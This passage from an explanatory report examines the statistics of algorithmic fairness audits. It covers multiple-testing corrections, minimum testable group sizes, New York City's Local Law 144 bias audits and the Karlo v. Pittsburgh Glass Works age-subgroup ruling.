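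Companies seem to have improved most where auditors had already looked. *Saving Face* (2020) tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on several tasks and found that, with few exceptions, they performed worst for darker-skinned people and for women. For gender classification, the disparities were notably larger at Clarifai, the only one of the three that no public audit had covered. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found that Microsoft's accuracy on the parliamentary portraits was at least 93.4% for every group, but warned that companies might by then have trained on those portraits. An open-source classifier trained for that study had disparities similar to those of the 2017 products.

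The problem persists in some freely available software. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three classifiers on AI-generated faces from two image generators. Two of the classifiers were least accurate for Black women. InsightFace correctly classified 39.5% or 58.5% of these faces, depending on the generator, and DeepFace 32.5% or 58.5%. The third classifier, FairFace, was correct at least 95.5% of the time for women of every race, which suggests that the images did not cause the other classifiers' errors.

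### What a correction costs

A correction for many tests requires larger samples, but the increase is smaller than one might expect. A test detects a gap when the measured gap exceeds a cut-off of z standard errors. To have an 80% chance of this, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off. The number of people needed in each of two equally large groups with true rates p₁ and p₂ is therefore

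n = (z + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The correction affects only the first factor. For a single test at the 5% level, z is 1.96 and the factor is 7.85. For ten tests, z is 2.81 and the factor is 13.3, or 1.7 times as large. The last two columns show the people needed per group to detect two different gaps in error rates (own calculations):

| Number of tests | Cut-off for z | Sample relative to one test | 10% against 15% | 10% against 30% |
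|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1 | 680 | 60 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 1.7 | 1,160 | 100 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 2.4 | 1,630 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 3.1 | 2,090 | 180 |

The required sample size grows slowly with the number of tests because the tails of a normal curve thin out quickly, so a small increase in the cut-off removes most chance results. Even a million tests would require only about five times the sample for one test. Looking for a gap half as wide requires roughly four times as many people, a larger increase than correcting for 1,000 tests.

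The correction makes real disparities much harder to detect if the auditor cannot collect more data. With 680 people per group, correcting for 1,000 tests lowers the chance of detecting the difference between a 10% rate and a 15% rate from 80% to about 10% (own calculation).

But an auditor with 1,000 groups would need 680,000 people to have 680 in each, even without correcting for multiple tests. Comparing each group with everyone else, instead of with another small group, lowers this to about 400 people per group. With 10,000 people in total, each group would have ten on average. A single test would have a good chance of detecting a gap between two groups that small only if their error rates were, for example, 10% and at least 60% (own calculations). Dropping the correction would therefore do little to help auditors detect disparities in most intersectional groups.

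### The smallest testable group

Ferrara and colleagues adapt the test to the size of the group. They compare a group's selection rate with that of everyone else. If at least 30 people were selected and at least 30 rejected, both inside and outside the group, they use a Wald test, which judges the gap by its z-score. Z-scores are unreliable for smaller counts, so they then switch to a Bayesian method:

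1. The auditor starts with a flat prior, which treats every possible division of people among the four categories (selected or rejected, inside or outside the group) as equally likely.
2. The auditor updates the prior with the observed counts to get a posterior distribution.
3. A computer draws many sets of rates from the posterior and calculates the gap for each.
4. The auditor reports a disparity if the middle 95% of these gaps does not include zero.

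This method implies a minimum size below which no result can show that a group is disadvantaged. Suppose the system rejects a known share q of everyone else and all n members of the group. The posterior probability that the group's true rejection rate is below q is then q^(n + 1), which must be under 2.5%. If q is 50%, this probability is 3.1% for a group of four and 1.6% for a group of five. A group of four therefore cannot produce a finding, even if the system rejects all of them. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this range the "no-power zone". The smallest testable groups are as follows (own calculations; the 35 matches the published figure):

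| Share of everyone else rejected | One test | 2,592 tests, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 people | 9 people |
| 50% | 5 people | 16 people |
| 70% | 10 people | 32 people |
| 90% | 35 people | 109 people |

These minimums apply only when the system rejects everyone in the group, so detecting a smaller gap requires more people. They are highest for selective systems, because a group's rejection rate cannot be far above average when the average is already 90%.

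The Bayesian method does not guarantee a 5% limit on false findings. If a fair system rejects 30% of everyone, the method finds a disparity in about 7.6% of groups of ten. If a fair system selects 10% of everyone, a one-person group counts as favoured whenever its member is selected, so one in ten one-person groups produces a false finding (own calculations). An auditor with thousands of tiny groups should use an exact test or set a minimum group size.

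Ferrara and colleagues also compared their test's results with the measure used by Kearns and colleagues, which weights each disparity by group size. In the COMPAS and census income data, no single threshold for the weighted disparity separated the groups that the test flagged from the rest. The two standards therefore disagree, but the comparison can't show which is better, because nobody knows the true disparities in those data.

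*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes a simulation in which a model's true approval rate for qualified people was 85% in a large reference group and 70% in the small groups. A significance test detected this 15-point gap only 9% of the time when a small group had about five qualified people, 52% of the time with about 30, and 95% with about 120. In a related simulation, groups of various sizes with no gap produced a finding about 7% of the time. A finding for a group of five is therefore only slightly more likely when there is a real gap than when there is none.

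### Presuming a model fair or unfair

When the data cannot settle the question, the verdict depends on who has to prove what. Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests, both of which ask whether a model works well enough for every group, not whether it works equally well. The auditor sets a minimum standard c, such as 70% accuracy, and calculates each group's standard error from its measured accuracy m and size n:

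standard error = √(m(1 − m)/n)

The "optimist" presumes that the model is fair and rejects it only if some group's measured accuracy, m, plus 1.64 standard errors is below the standard, c. The "pessimist" presumes that the model is unfair and accepts it only if m minus 1.64 standard errors is above c for every group. If c is 70% and a group has 1,000 people, the optimist rejects the model when the group's measured accuracy is below about 67.5%, while the pessimist requires more than about 72.3% (own calculations).

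The optimist's test needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because a single unlucky group is enough to condemn the model.

The pessimist's test needs no correction for multiple testing. Suppose the model falls short for one group. The auditor can approve the model only if every group passes, and this group passes at most about 5% of the time. The chance of wrongly approving the model is therefore also at most about 5%, whether there are ten groups or 10,000. Himmelreich and colleagues set multiple testing aside as something their approach still has to address, but the pessimist's test already addresses it. Cherian and Candès need a correction because they certify groups one at a time, so each certificate is another chance to make a mistake.

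The drawback is that a good model may have almost no chance of passing. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for every group, the standard is 70%, and the auditor has 10,000 people to divide into separate groups of equal size (own calculations):

| Groups | People per group | Chance that one group passes | Chance that all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 25 | 400 | 99.9% | 97% |
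| 50 | 200 | 95% | 8% |
| 100 | 100 | 81% | about one in a billion |

The model and the total amount of data are the same in every row. Dividing people more finely reduces each group's chance of passing and requires more groups to pass. A developer could exploit this by merging small groups until the model passed, so a regulator should specify the groups in advance.

Very small groups can make approval impossible. A model with true accuracy c gets all n predictions right with probability c^n. A perfect record shows that accuracy exceeds the standard only if a model exactly at the standard would have less than a 5% chance of achieving it. That takes at least nine people for a standard of 70%, 29 for 90% and 59 for 95% (own calculations). If an audit with a 70% standard includes even one group of eight, no model can pass an exact version of the pessimist's test.

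Himmelreich and colleagues' formula hides this problem when a model is right about everyone in a group, because the standard error is then zero. One correct prediction about one person would count as proof of perfect accuracy. The researchers also calculated, for each of 18 datasets, the highest standard that the model could meet under the pessimist's test. In six datasets, a group of 12 people or fewer set that limit. In the census income data, the limit came from ten men in their sixties under the pessimist's test and from 4,256 white men in their fifties under the optimist's.

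The optimist's test has the opposite weakness, because a developer with little data is likely to pass and collecting more might reveal a problem. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this but found that the optimist's score tended to rise as they trained models on more data about the group that set the limit. This is less reassuring than it seems. The people on whom they measured accuracy included those in the training data, so part of the improvement may come from testing the models on people they were trained on.

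Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the pessimist's test may be more appropriate where errors carry greater ethical risks. This is sensible if the groups are large enough for a good model to pass. If the groups are too small, good and bad models alike will fail the pessimist's test and pass the optimist's.

### Evidence about how the system decides

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group without a significant disparity as unresolved, not as fairly treated. In its audits of a German credit dataset, each audit covered about 31 overlapping groups but only 500 applicants, and found an average of 0.3 significant violations. This low count could mean that the model was fair or that the groups were too small to test. The paper also recommends publishing each group's size, measured disparity and confidence interval, along with the smallest disparity the test could reliably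 have detected.

The auditor can then collect more data or combine similar groups. Shrinkage is another option, but it can hide a real outlier. If there is reason to suspect harm and the group is still too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining how the system makes decisions. Relevant evidence includes the information it uses, how a protected attribute could affect the outcome, and records of how people use the system.

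Research after *Gender Shades* examined whether skin tone itself caused such errors. Buolamwini and Gebru had cautioned that skin colour might not be the whole cause, because it could be associated with facial shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes an experiment in which Muthukumar changed only the skin tone in the parliamentary portraits, with minimal effect on an open-source classifier's answers. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) reports that most of the misclassified darker women had short hair, which led the researchers to test the influence of hair. The commercial products may have worked differently, but if skin tone was not the direct cause, brighter photos alone would not have fixed the errors.

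Experiments like Muthukumar's are useful for tiny groups because the auditor can create the data. If only ten members of a group applied for a job, an auditor can take 1,000 other applications, change the details that indicate membership, and see how many decisions change. The résumé tests did this with names. But such a test covers only the details the auditor thinks to change, so it would miss a penalty for career breaks if these were common in the group but absent from the test applications.

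Another method compares how a model reaches its decisions for different groups. Ferrara describes an "Equal Treatment Inspector", which first estimates how much each feature contributed to each decision. A second model then tries to predict people's protected attribute from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the original model's decisions rest on different factors for different groups. This can reveal unequal treatment even when selection rates are equal, for example if one feature helps a group and another hurts it by the same amount. But the contributions may also differ because the groups differ in relevant qualifications, so a positive result needs further investigation. The second model also has to be trained on members of the group, so having only ten of them is as much a problem here as in a test of outcomes.

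## New York City's bias audit law

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to publish a yearly bias audit of any software that plays a decisive part in screening applicants. A full audit compares 23 groups, some of them tiny, and the rules don't require a significance test, so even a fair tool should often show a gap. In one early collection of audits, about 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, but in a larger collection, more than half the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

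### Twenty-three ratios and no pass mark

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021. For a tool that selects applicants, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* of the Rules of the City of New York requires a selection rate and an impact ratio for each of two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and the 14 combinations of the two, which makes 23 ratios. In each of these three comparisons, the group with the highest selection rate has a ratio of 1 by definition, so 20 ratios can show a gap. If a tool sorts applicants into several classes, the auditor repeats the calculations for each class. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

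The law sets no pass mark for audits. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* that the law doesn't require employers to act on the results, although other laws forbid discrimination. The department lets auditors use test data if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant bias audit", but it has set no requirement for statistical significance. The phrase is also confused, because significance is a property of a particular gap between groups, not of an audit.

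In one of the two worked examples in the rules, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and 14 of the 23 ratios are below 0.8. The lowest is 0.33, for Asian women. A chi-squared test across the 14 combinations of sex and race gives a p-value of about 0.53, so a perfectly fair tool would produce at least this much variation about half the time (own calculation). Many readers would nevertheless conclude from the ratios that the tool discriminates.

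The other example has 2,571 applicants, and only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8 (0.789). The tool selected seven of the 17 women. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90 (own calculation).

### Why 2% is the wrong unit

The rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the auditor must justify the omission and still publish the category's size and its selection or scoring rate.

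Sampling noise depends on how many people are in a group, not on their share of the data. The table shows the smallest group that an auditor cannot exclude. It also shows how often such a group's selection rate would fall below 40% if its true rate were 50%, which would mean a ratio below 0.8 if the most selected group's rate were exactly 50% (own calculations):

| People in the audit | Smallest group that needs a ratio | Chance that its rate falls below 40% |
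|---|---|---|
| 168 | 4 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 13% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | practically zero |

The 2% limit can therefore require auditors to include very small groups and let them exclude large ones. In the example with 168 applicants, the auditor has to keep two groups of four people because each makes up 2.4% of the data. In an audit of a million people, the auditor could exclude a group of 19,000, whose selection rate would have a standard error of less than half a percentage point.

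Collecting more data can even allow an auditor to exclude a group. Suppose 30 of an employer's 1,000 applicants are Native American. Because they make up 3% of the data, the audit must include an impact ratio for them. If the auditor adds data from a second employer, where 10 of 2,000 applicants are Native American, the number of Native American applicants rises to 40. But they now make up only 1.3% of the data, so the auditor may exclude them.

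Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to abolish the exclusion because it removes groups that are often the most vulnerable to bias. In their census figures, Native American and Pacific Islander New Yorkers each make up well below 2% of the population, men of two or more races 1.6%, and women of two or more races 1.8%. If applicants had the same demographics as the city, an auditor could leave out eight of the 23 ratios (own calculation).

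A minimum number of people would work better than a percentage, though the right number depends on the tool's selection rate. To keep the chance of a misleading ratio below 1%, a group needs about 140 people if the tool selects half of all applicants and about 1,200 if it selects a tenth (own calculations, treating the highest group's rate as exact).

### What the published audits show

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Thirteen of the reports were unique, and these contained 386 impact ratios. The researchers reported that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, but they counted only nine below it, which would make the share almost 98%.

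Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and position as one audit. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

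The two studies are more compatible than they look. If 4% of ratios are below 0.8 and an audit has 20 ratios that could fall below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96^20, or 56%, assuming independence (own calculation). The ratios overlap and many audits report fewer than 20, so the match with 53% is partly luck. Still, the calculation shows how the same tools can look almost free of disparities or suspect, depending on whether researchers count ratios or audits.

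Gerchick and colleagues compare the ratios with 0.8 but don't test whether chance could explain those below it. The direction of the gaps gives a rough indication of whether it could. Among the sets of results with a low ratio, 41% included a non-White group whose rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other 59% showed few clear trends. Chance could explain that, but so could differences in the tools' biases.

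Gerchick and colleagues also found that some of the 116 audits seemed to report results from the same analysis, even though they were posted by different employers, including JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Counting each audit separately would count such an analysis several times, whether or not it contains a low ratio.

### How missing data could reverse the results

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not reported their race or sex. Auditors must publish the number of these applicants but leave them out of the ratios, and the city forbids auditors to infer the missing information. In several audits, the people left out far outnumbered those included.

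Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these people could change each ratio. If x applicants are missing from the data, all of them might belong to the group in question, and the tool might have rejected or selected them all. The group's true selection rate then lies between

selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Dividing both limits by the highest group's rate gives the range for the ratio.

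The larger example in the rules includes 250 people of unknown sex or race. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 51.7% of White applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate was 0.84. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had selected them all (own calculations).

Across the published audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if everyone missing belonged to one group and the tool rejected them all. The data can't rule out this worst case, but the figure is little evidence of what is likely. The worst cases for different groups also can't all be true together, because the missing people can't all belong to several groups.

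Gerchick and colleagues therefore tried the milder assumption that the missing people have the same mix of groups as everyone else. Under this assumption, the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 drops to 28%. In the rules' example, about 38 of the 250 would be Black, and the ratio would be between 0.77 and 0.94 (own calculation). This range still includes the case where the tool rejected all 38, which is unlikely unless people's reasons for not answering are related to how they score.

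An auditor could narrow these ranges with almost no extra work by publishing the selection rate of the people with missing data, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the tool selected 120 of those 250 people, at most 130 of them could be rejected Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio for Black applicants would rise from 0.51 to 0.63 (own calculation).

### Why so few ratios are low

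The best-supported explanation is that many audits are large. If a fair tool selects half of all applicants from 14 groups of equal size, at least one ratio would be below 0.8 in about 95% of audits with 100 people per group, about 3% with 500, and less than one in 10,000 with 1,000 (own calculations). Audits can get this large because employers that use the same tool may combine their data, even if they hire for different jobs.

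DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), which Pfizer posted, shows the effect. HireVue sells online assessments, and the audit of its communication assessment covers about 29,000 applicants to several employers. The racial groups with a published ratio have between 854 and 12,806 members, and the lowest ratio is 0.87. In the tables for adaptability and agreeableness, two ratios are below 0.8. Both are 0.79, for groups of only 63 and 97 people.

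Pooling can also hide real gaps. DCI calculates the ratios separately for each employer's use of the tool, then takes their geometric mean. If a group's ratio is 0.7 at one employer and 1.2 at another, the published figure is 0.92 (own calculation). This method avoids the false gaps that can arise from merging different applicant pools, but readers still cannot see the 0.7 ratio.

DCI's method also needs one comparison group that is large enough at most employers, which may not be the group selected most often. In the agreeableness results by race and sex, the comparison group is Black women. The lowest ratio is 0.87, and Asian women have a ratio of 1.22. Measured against Asian women, Black men would have a ratio of about 0.77 and women of two or more races about 0.71 (own calculations, assuming the averages cover the same employers). A fixed comparison group avoids the bias of choosing,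 after seeing the results, a group whose rate is highest partly by luck. But here it also means that two ratios pass the four-fifths rule that would fail it against Asian women. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of audits, mostly in DCI's audits of HireVue.

Scoring against the median has a more subtle effect. Suppose that a tool's scores follow a normal curve and that one small group scores 0.2 standard deviations lower on average than everyone else. Its impact ratio depends on where the employer sets the cut-off (own calculations):

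| Share of everyone else who pass | Share of the group who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 0.92 |
| 50% (the median) | 42% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.58 |

An employer that interviews the top tenth would fail the four-fifths rule, while the audit of the same tool would show a ratio of 0.84 at the median. The median also produces fewer gaps by chance. A group of 100 that the tool treats fairly has a 1.8% chance of a ratio below 0.8 at the median, but a 21% chance if the cut-off admits a tenth of applicants (own calculation, treating the other applicants' selection rate as exact). For an employer that passes most applicants, the median is the stricter standard. Nobody has measured how many published ratios would change at employers' real cut-offs.

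Wright and colleagues found that auditors had used the 2% rule to omit 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups. Chance would have produced gaps most often in these groups because they are small. If a quarter of the omitted ratios had been below 0.8, the audits would have published roughly 20 more low ratios than the nine they did (own calculation).

Some audits don't measure outcomes for real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the reports they collected. In one case, invented applicants received scores from a random number generator, which is fair by construction. In another, every group in the test data had the same selection rate.

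The remaining explanation is that employers with bad results keep them private. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. One employer may therefore need an audit for software that another can use without one. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though many of the others may not use a tool the law covers.

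There is some direct evidence that employers withhold audits. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Some also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8. An employer may reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the city's fines, which would total at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

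But employers don't always withhold audits with a low ratio, since 53% of the published audits contain one. Many tools may also really have small average gaps, because vendors know about the four-fifths rule and can adjust their products to meet it. We can't tell from the published audits how much each explanation contributes, because the withheld audits are missing.

### What auditors, vendors and campaigners want

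Few of the people who work with the law defend its statistics. DCI notes in its HireVue audit that several of the city's requirements depart from current professional practice. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts, most of whom described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they still had to address for their clients. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The researchers conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the law so much that most companies considered their tools exempt.

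Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company Eticas sells auditing software, want audits to use only data from the previous 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York. This would make the results more relevant but much noisier. If half of 30,000 applicants applied in the last year, and a tenth of those applied in New York, 1,500 would remain. Split equally among 14 groups, that is about 107 people each, and a fair tool would nearly always have at least one ratio below 0.8 (own calculation). Removing the 2% exclusion as well would add even smaller groups. Both proposals would need a significance test.

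The American Civil Liberties Union has long argued that audits like these are incomplete. Several of its staff worked on Gerchick and colleagues' study, which recommends covering more protected characteristics, such as age, disability and pregnancy. The law's omission of age and disability is a serious gap, but adding just those two, with two categories each, would raise the number of combinations from 14 to 56.

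Vendors have claimed more for their audits than the data support. One wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another company's dashboard showed every audit result in green, although the audit used only test data. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor that gave "passed" verdicts to tools with most demographic data missing, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

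### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The city has enforced the law weakly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". Three-quarters of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

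In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including closer reviews of bias audits. It declined to look for violations without a complaint, citing limited resources, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That claim is hard to assess because an applicant who sees no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

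The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner this year. It also advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

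The City Council held a hearing on a package of AI bills in October 2026. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several of the bills would make businesses comply with standards nobody has yet defined. Employers could already make the same objection to the "statistically significant bias audit". The city's online text of the audit rule shows no changes since its adoption in April 2023.

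Stricter enforcement of the rule as written would produce more audits but wouldn't make them easier to interpret. The department can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day for using a tool without an audit or the required notices, but not for a low ratio. Claims of discrimination go to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which would have to decide for itself whether a ratio of 0.79 for 17 people is evidence of discrimination.

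## Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works: subgroups and multiple tests in court

An agency deciding what a low ratio proves can look to the federal courts, which have weighed such evidence since the 1970s. In 2017, one appeals court considered the Bonferroni correction in a case about layoffs at a car-glass company. The judges held that workers over 50 could sue even if the company had not clearly disadvantaged workers over 40 as a whole. They also held that an expert who tests several groups without a correction can usually still testify. Managers chose whom to lay off, but the same statistical questions arise when software makes the choice.

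### A layoff tested at four ages

In March 2009 Pittsburgh Glass Works laid off about 100 salaried employees. Managers in more than 40 locations or divisions chose whom to lay off without training or written guidelines and did not record their reasons, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* (2017). Several of the dismissed employees, all over 50, sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. They relied partly on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects, without proof of intent.

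Their statistical expert was Michael Campion, a professor of management. The trial judge, McVerry (2015), recounts in *Karlo et al v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* that Campion used data on 876 employees to compare dismissal rates above and below the ages of 40, 45, 50 and 55. The z-score was 1.51 at age 40, which is not significant, but ranged from 2.15 to 2.46 at the three higher ages, all significant at the 5% level.

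All four comparisons also failed the four-fifths rule, but this result depended on how Campion applied it. He divided the younger group's dismissal rate by the older group's, which gave 0.69 at age 40. The published figures imply that the company dismissed about 12% of employees over 40 and 8.5% of the rest. If Campion had compared the shares who kept their jobs, the ratio would have been about 0.96 (own calculations).

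A gap can appear at 50 and not at 40 because the over-40 group includes people in their forties, who may have done well. Here is an invented layoff:

| Age | Employees | Laid off |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 250 | 25 (10%) |
| 40 to 49 | 300 | 18 (6%) |
| 50 and over | 450 | 63 (14%) |

The company lays off 10.8% of employees over 40 and 10% of younger employees, a difference with a z-score of only 0.4. But it lays off 14% of employees over 50 and 7.8% of everyone younger, which gives a z-score of 3.2 (own calculations).

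### Four tests or five

The company hired the statistician James Rosenberger, who argued for a Bonferroni correction. Rosenberger counted five age groups, including one for people over 60, and divided 0.05 by five to get a cut-off of 0.01. Campion's smallest p-value was about 0.014, so none of the results remained significant. McVerry called Campion's analysis "data-snooping, plain and simple" and excluded it, partly because it lacked a correction.

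*Brief of Appellants and Joint Appendix* (Fox, Horowitz and Cordes, 2016) quotes Campion's reply that data snooping means running a huge number of analyses in the hope of finding something. Campion had tested one hypothesis, that the risk of dismissal rises with age, at a few evenly spaced ages. He also said he had tested only four groups. He had left out the over-60s because only 14 of them lost their jobs, too few for a useful test. He argued that because nearly all his results were significant, they were similar to replications in different samples.

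An expert who starts with a hypothesis still needs to correct for multiple tests. If the company had chosen 100 people at random, at least one of the four tests would still have been significant about 15% of the time (own estimate). A hypothesis does limit the number of tests, if the expert settles on the ages before seeing the data.

The comparison with replication also overstates the evidence, because everyone over 50 is also over 45. If a random layoff produced a significant gap at 50, the chance of another at 45 would be roughly one in three, compared with one in 20 for an unrelated test (own estimate). Agreement between Campion's results is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples.

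But the same overlap makes Bonferroni too strict. The table shows how often a random layoff would produce at least one z-score as large as Campion's highest, 2.46, in either direction (own estimates, assuming that 77%, 60%, 42%, 23% and 8% of employees were above the five ages):

| Age groups counted | Bonferroni's upper limit | Allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Five | 6.9% | 5.7% |

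With four groups and an allowance for overlap, the result is barely significant. If the group that Rosenberger tested is added, it falls just short of significance. The choice between one-sided and two-sided tests matters even more. The age discrimination law forbids favouring the young over the old, but not the reverse, so there is a good argument for a one-sided test. A one-sided test would halve every figure in the table and bring all four below 5%. But Campion had used two-sided tests, and changing the method after seeing the results would have invited another charge of data snooping.

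The data were therefore moderate evidence that the layoff affected older workers more, and both sides overstated their case. Campion could have avoided most of the dispute by treating age as continuous, for example with a logistic regression that tests in one step whether the odds of dismissal rise with age. He did report a supplementary single analysis, but neither court gave its result.

Schachtman Law, a legal blog, asks why Campion didn't start with such a method. The Bonferroni correction's limit holds for overlapping groups too, so the blog is wrong to suggest that they violate the correction's assumptions.

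### Weight, not admissibility

The Third Circuit reversed McVerry's decision to exclude the analysis. Federal judges must keep out unreliable expert testimony, but the appeals court held that an opinion needs only "good grounds" and does not have to be correct in every respect. McVerry had excluded the analysis after finding only a possible flaw in Campion's method. The appeals court reasoned that a missing correction may just reduce the weight a jury gives the evidence, and that the other side can challenge it through cross-examination and its own experts.

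The court left room for exceptions, citing a Texas securities case in which the judge applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction because an expert had made so many comparisons. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. It is never stricter than Bonferroni, but it would not have helped Campion because its first step is the same as Bonferroni's.

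Schachtman Law objects that whether to correct for multiple tests is a question of method, which judges are supposed to check. The blog contrasts the ruling with a 1993 English case in which the judge gave a study less weight because its authors had considered several hypotheses. But that judge also treated multiple testing as a matter of weight.

The Third Circuit's approach works reasonably well when everyone knows how many tests the expert ran. Rosenberger could make the point to a jury just by multiplying 0.014 by five. The approach works badly if an expert runs 40 tests and reports three, because the other side cannot correct for tests it doesn't know about. Judges could address this by requiring experts to disclose every comparison, without prescribing a particular correction.

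No court later decided whether Campion's analysis was reliable enough. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* records that the remaining parties settled privately and that the judge approved the dismissal in May 2017. In a separate trial, a jury had already awarded the lead plaintiff, Rudolph Karlo, $922,060 for retaliation.

### A "virtually infinite number" of subgroups

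The Third Circuit's other main ruling was that the law allows claims by subgroups such as workers over 50. The court reasoned that the statute forbids discrimination because of a person's age, not because the person is over 40. It also relied on *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), in which the Supreme Court rejected a "bottom-line" defence. Connecticut had used a promotion test that Black employees failed more often, then promoted enough of those who passed to give Black candidates a higher overall promotion rate. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the test, because the law protects individuals and promoting other Black employees did not help those the test excluded.

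Three other circuits had rejected subgroup claims. The Second Circuit worried in 1989 that any plaintiff could use their own age as the lower limit of a group. The Sixth Circuit followed it in an unpublished opinion. In 1999 the Eighth Circuit warned that employers would have to achieve equal results among a "virtually infinite number of age subgroups", and might have to consider age in layoffs to do so. In *Karlo* the company and its supporters repeated the Second Circuit's concern, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accused the plaintiffs of manipulating the age group to manufacture a claim.

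Testing more age groups raises the risk of a false finding, but by less than the number of groups suggests. With the five age limits that Rosenberger counted, a random layoff would produce at least one significant gap about 18% of the time. If an expert tried every age from 40 to 60, the chance would rise to about 28%. It would be 66% for 21 independent tests, but groups with neighbouring age limits contain nearly the same people (own estimates). The risk is still far above 5%, so an expert who chooses the age limit after seeing the data should not use an ordinary significance test.

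The Third Circuit also agreed that a subgroup may have a lower age limit but not an upper one, which rules out a claim by people aged 50 to 55, for example. An expert who could set both limits would have 231 possible bands between 40 and 60, instead of 21 groups (own calculation). Some judges have rejected suspicious lower limits. Fox and colleagues describe a 2015 case, *Petruska v. Reckitt Benckiser*, in which the plaintiff used a cut-off of 47.7 years to get a significant result.

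The court mainly answered that a disparity alone never makes an employer liable. The judges quoted an earlier observation that a neutral practice "will inevitably have some disproportionate impact on one group or another". Plaintiffs must therefore identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

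This is a good answer to the fear of automatic liability, but less so to the fear of lawsuits, because an employer may settle long before a court hears its defence. It is also weaker for race and sex, because employers accused under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers those traits, must meet the harder test of business necessity.

Because of the split, a worker's rights can depend on location. The Third Circuit covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, while New York is in the Second Circuit, where a 1989 decision bars such claims.

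### How large a gap has to be

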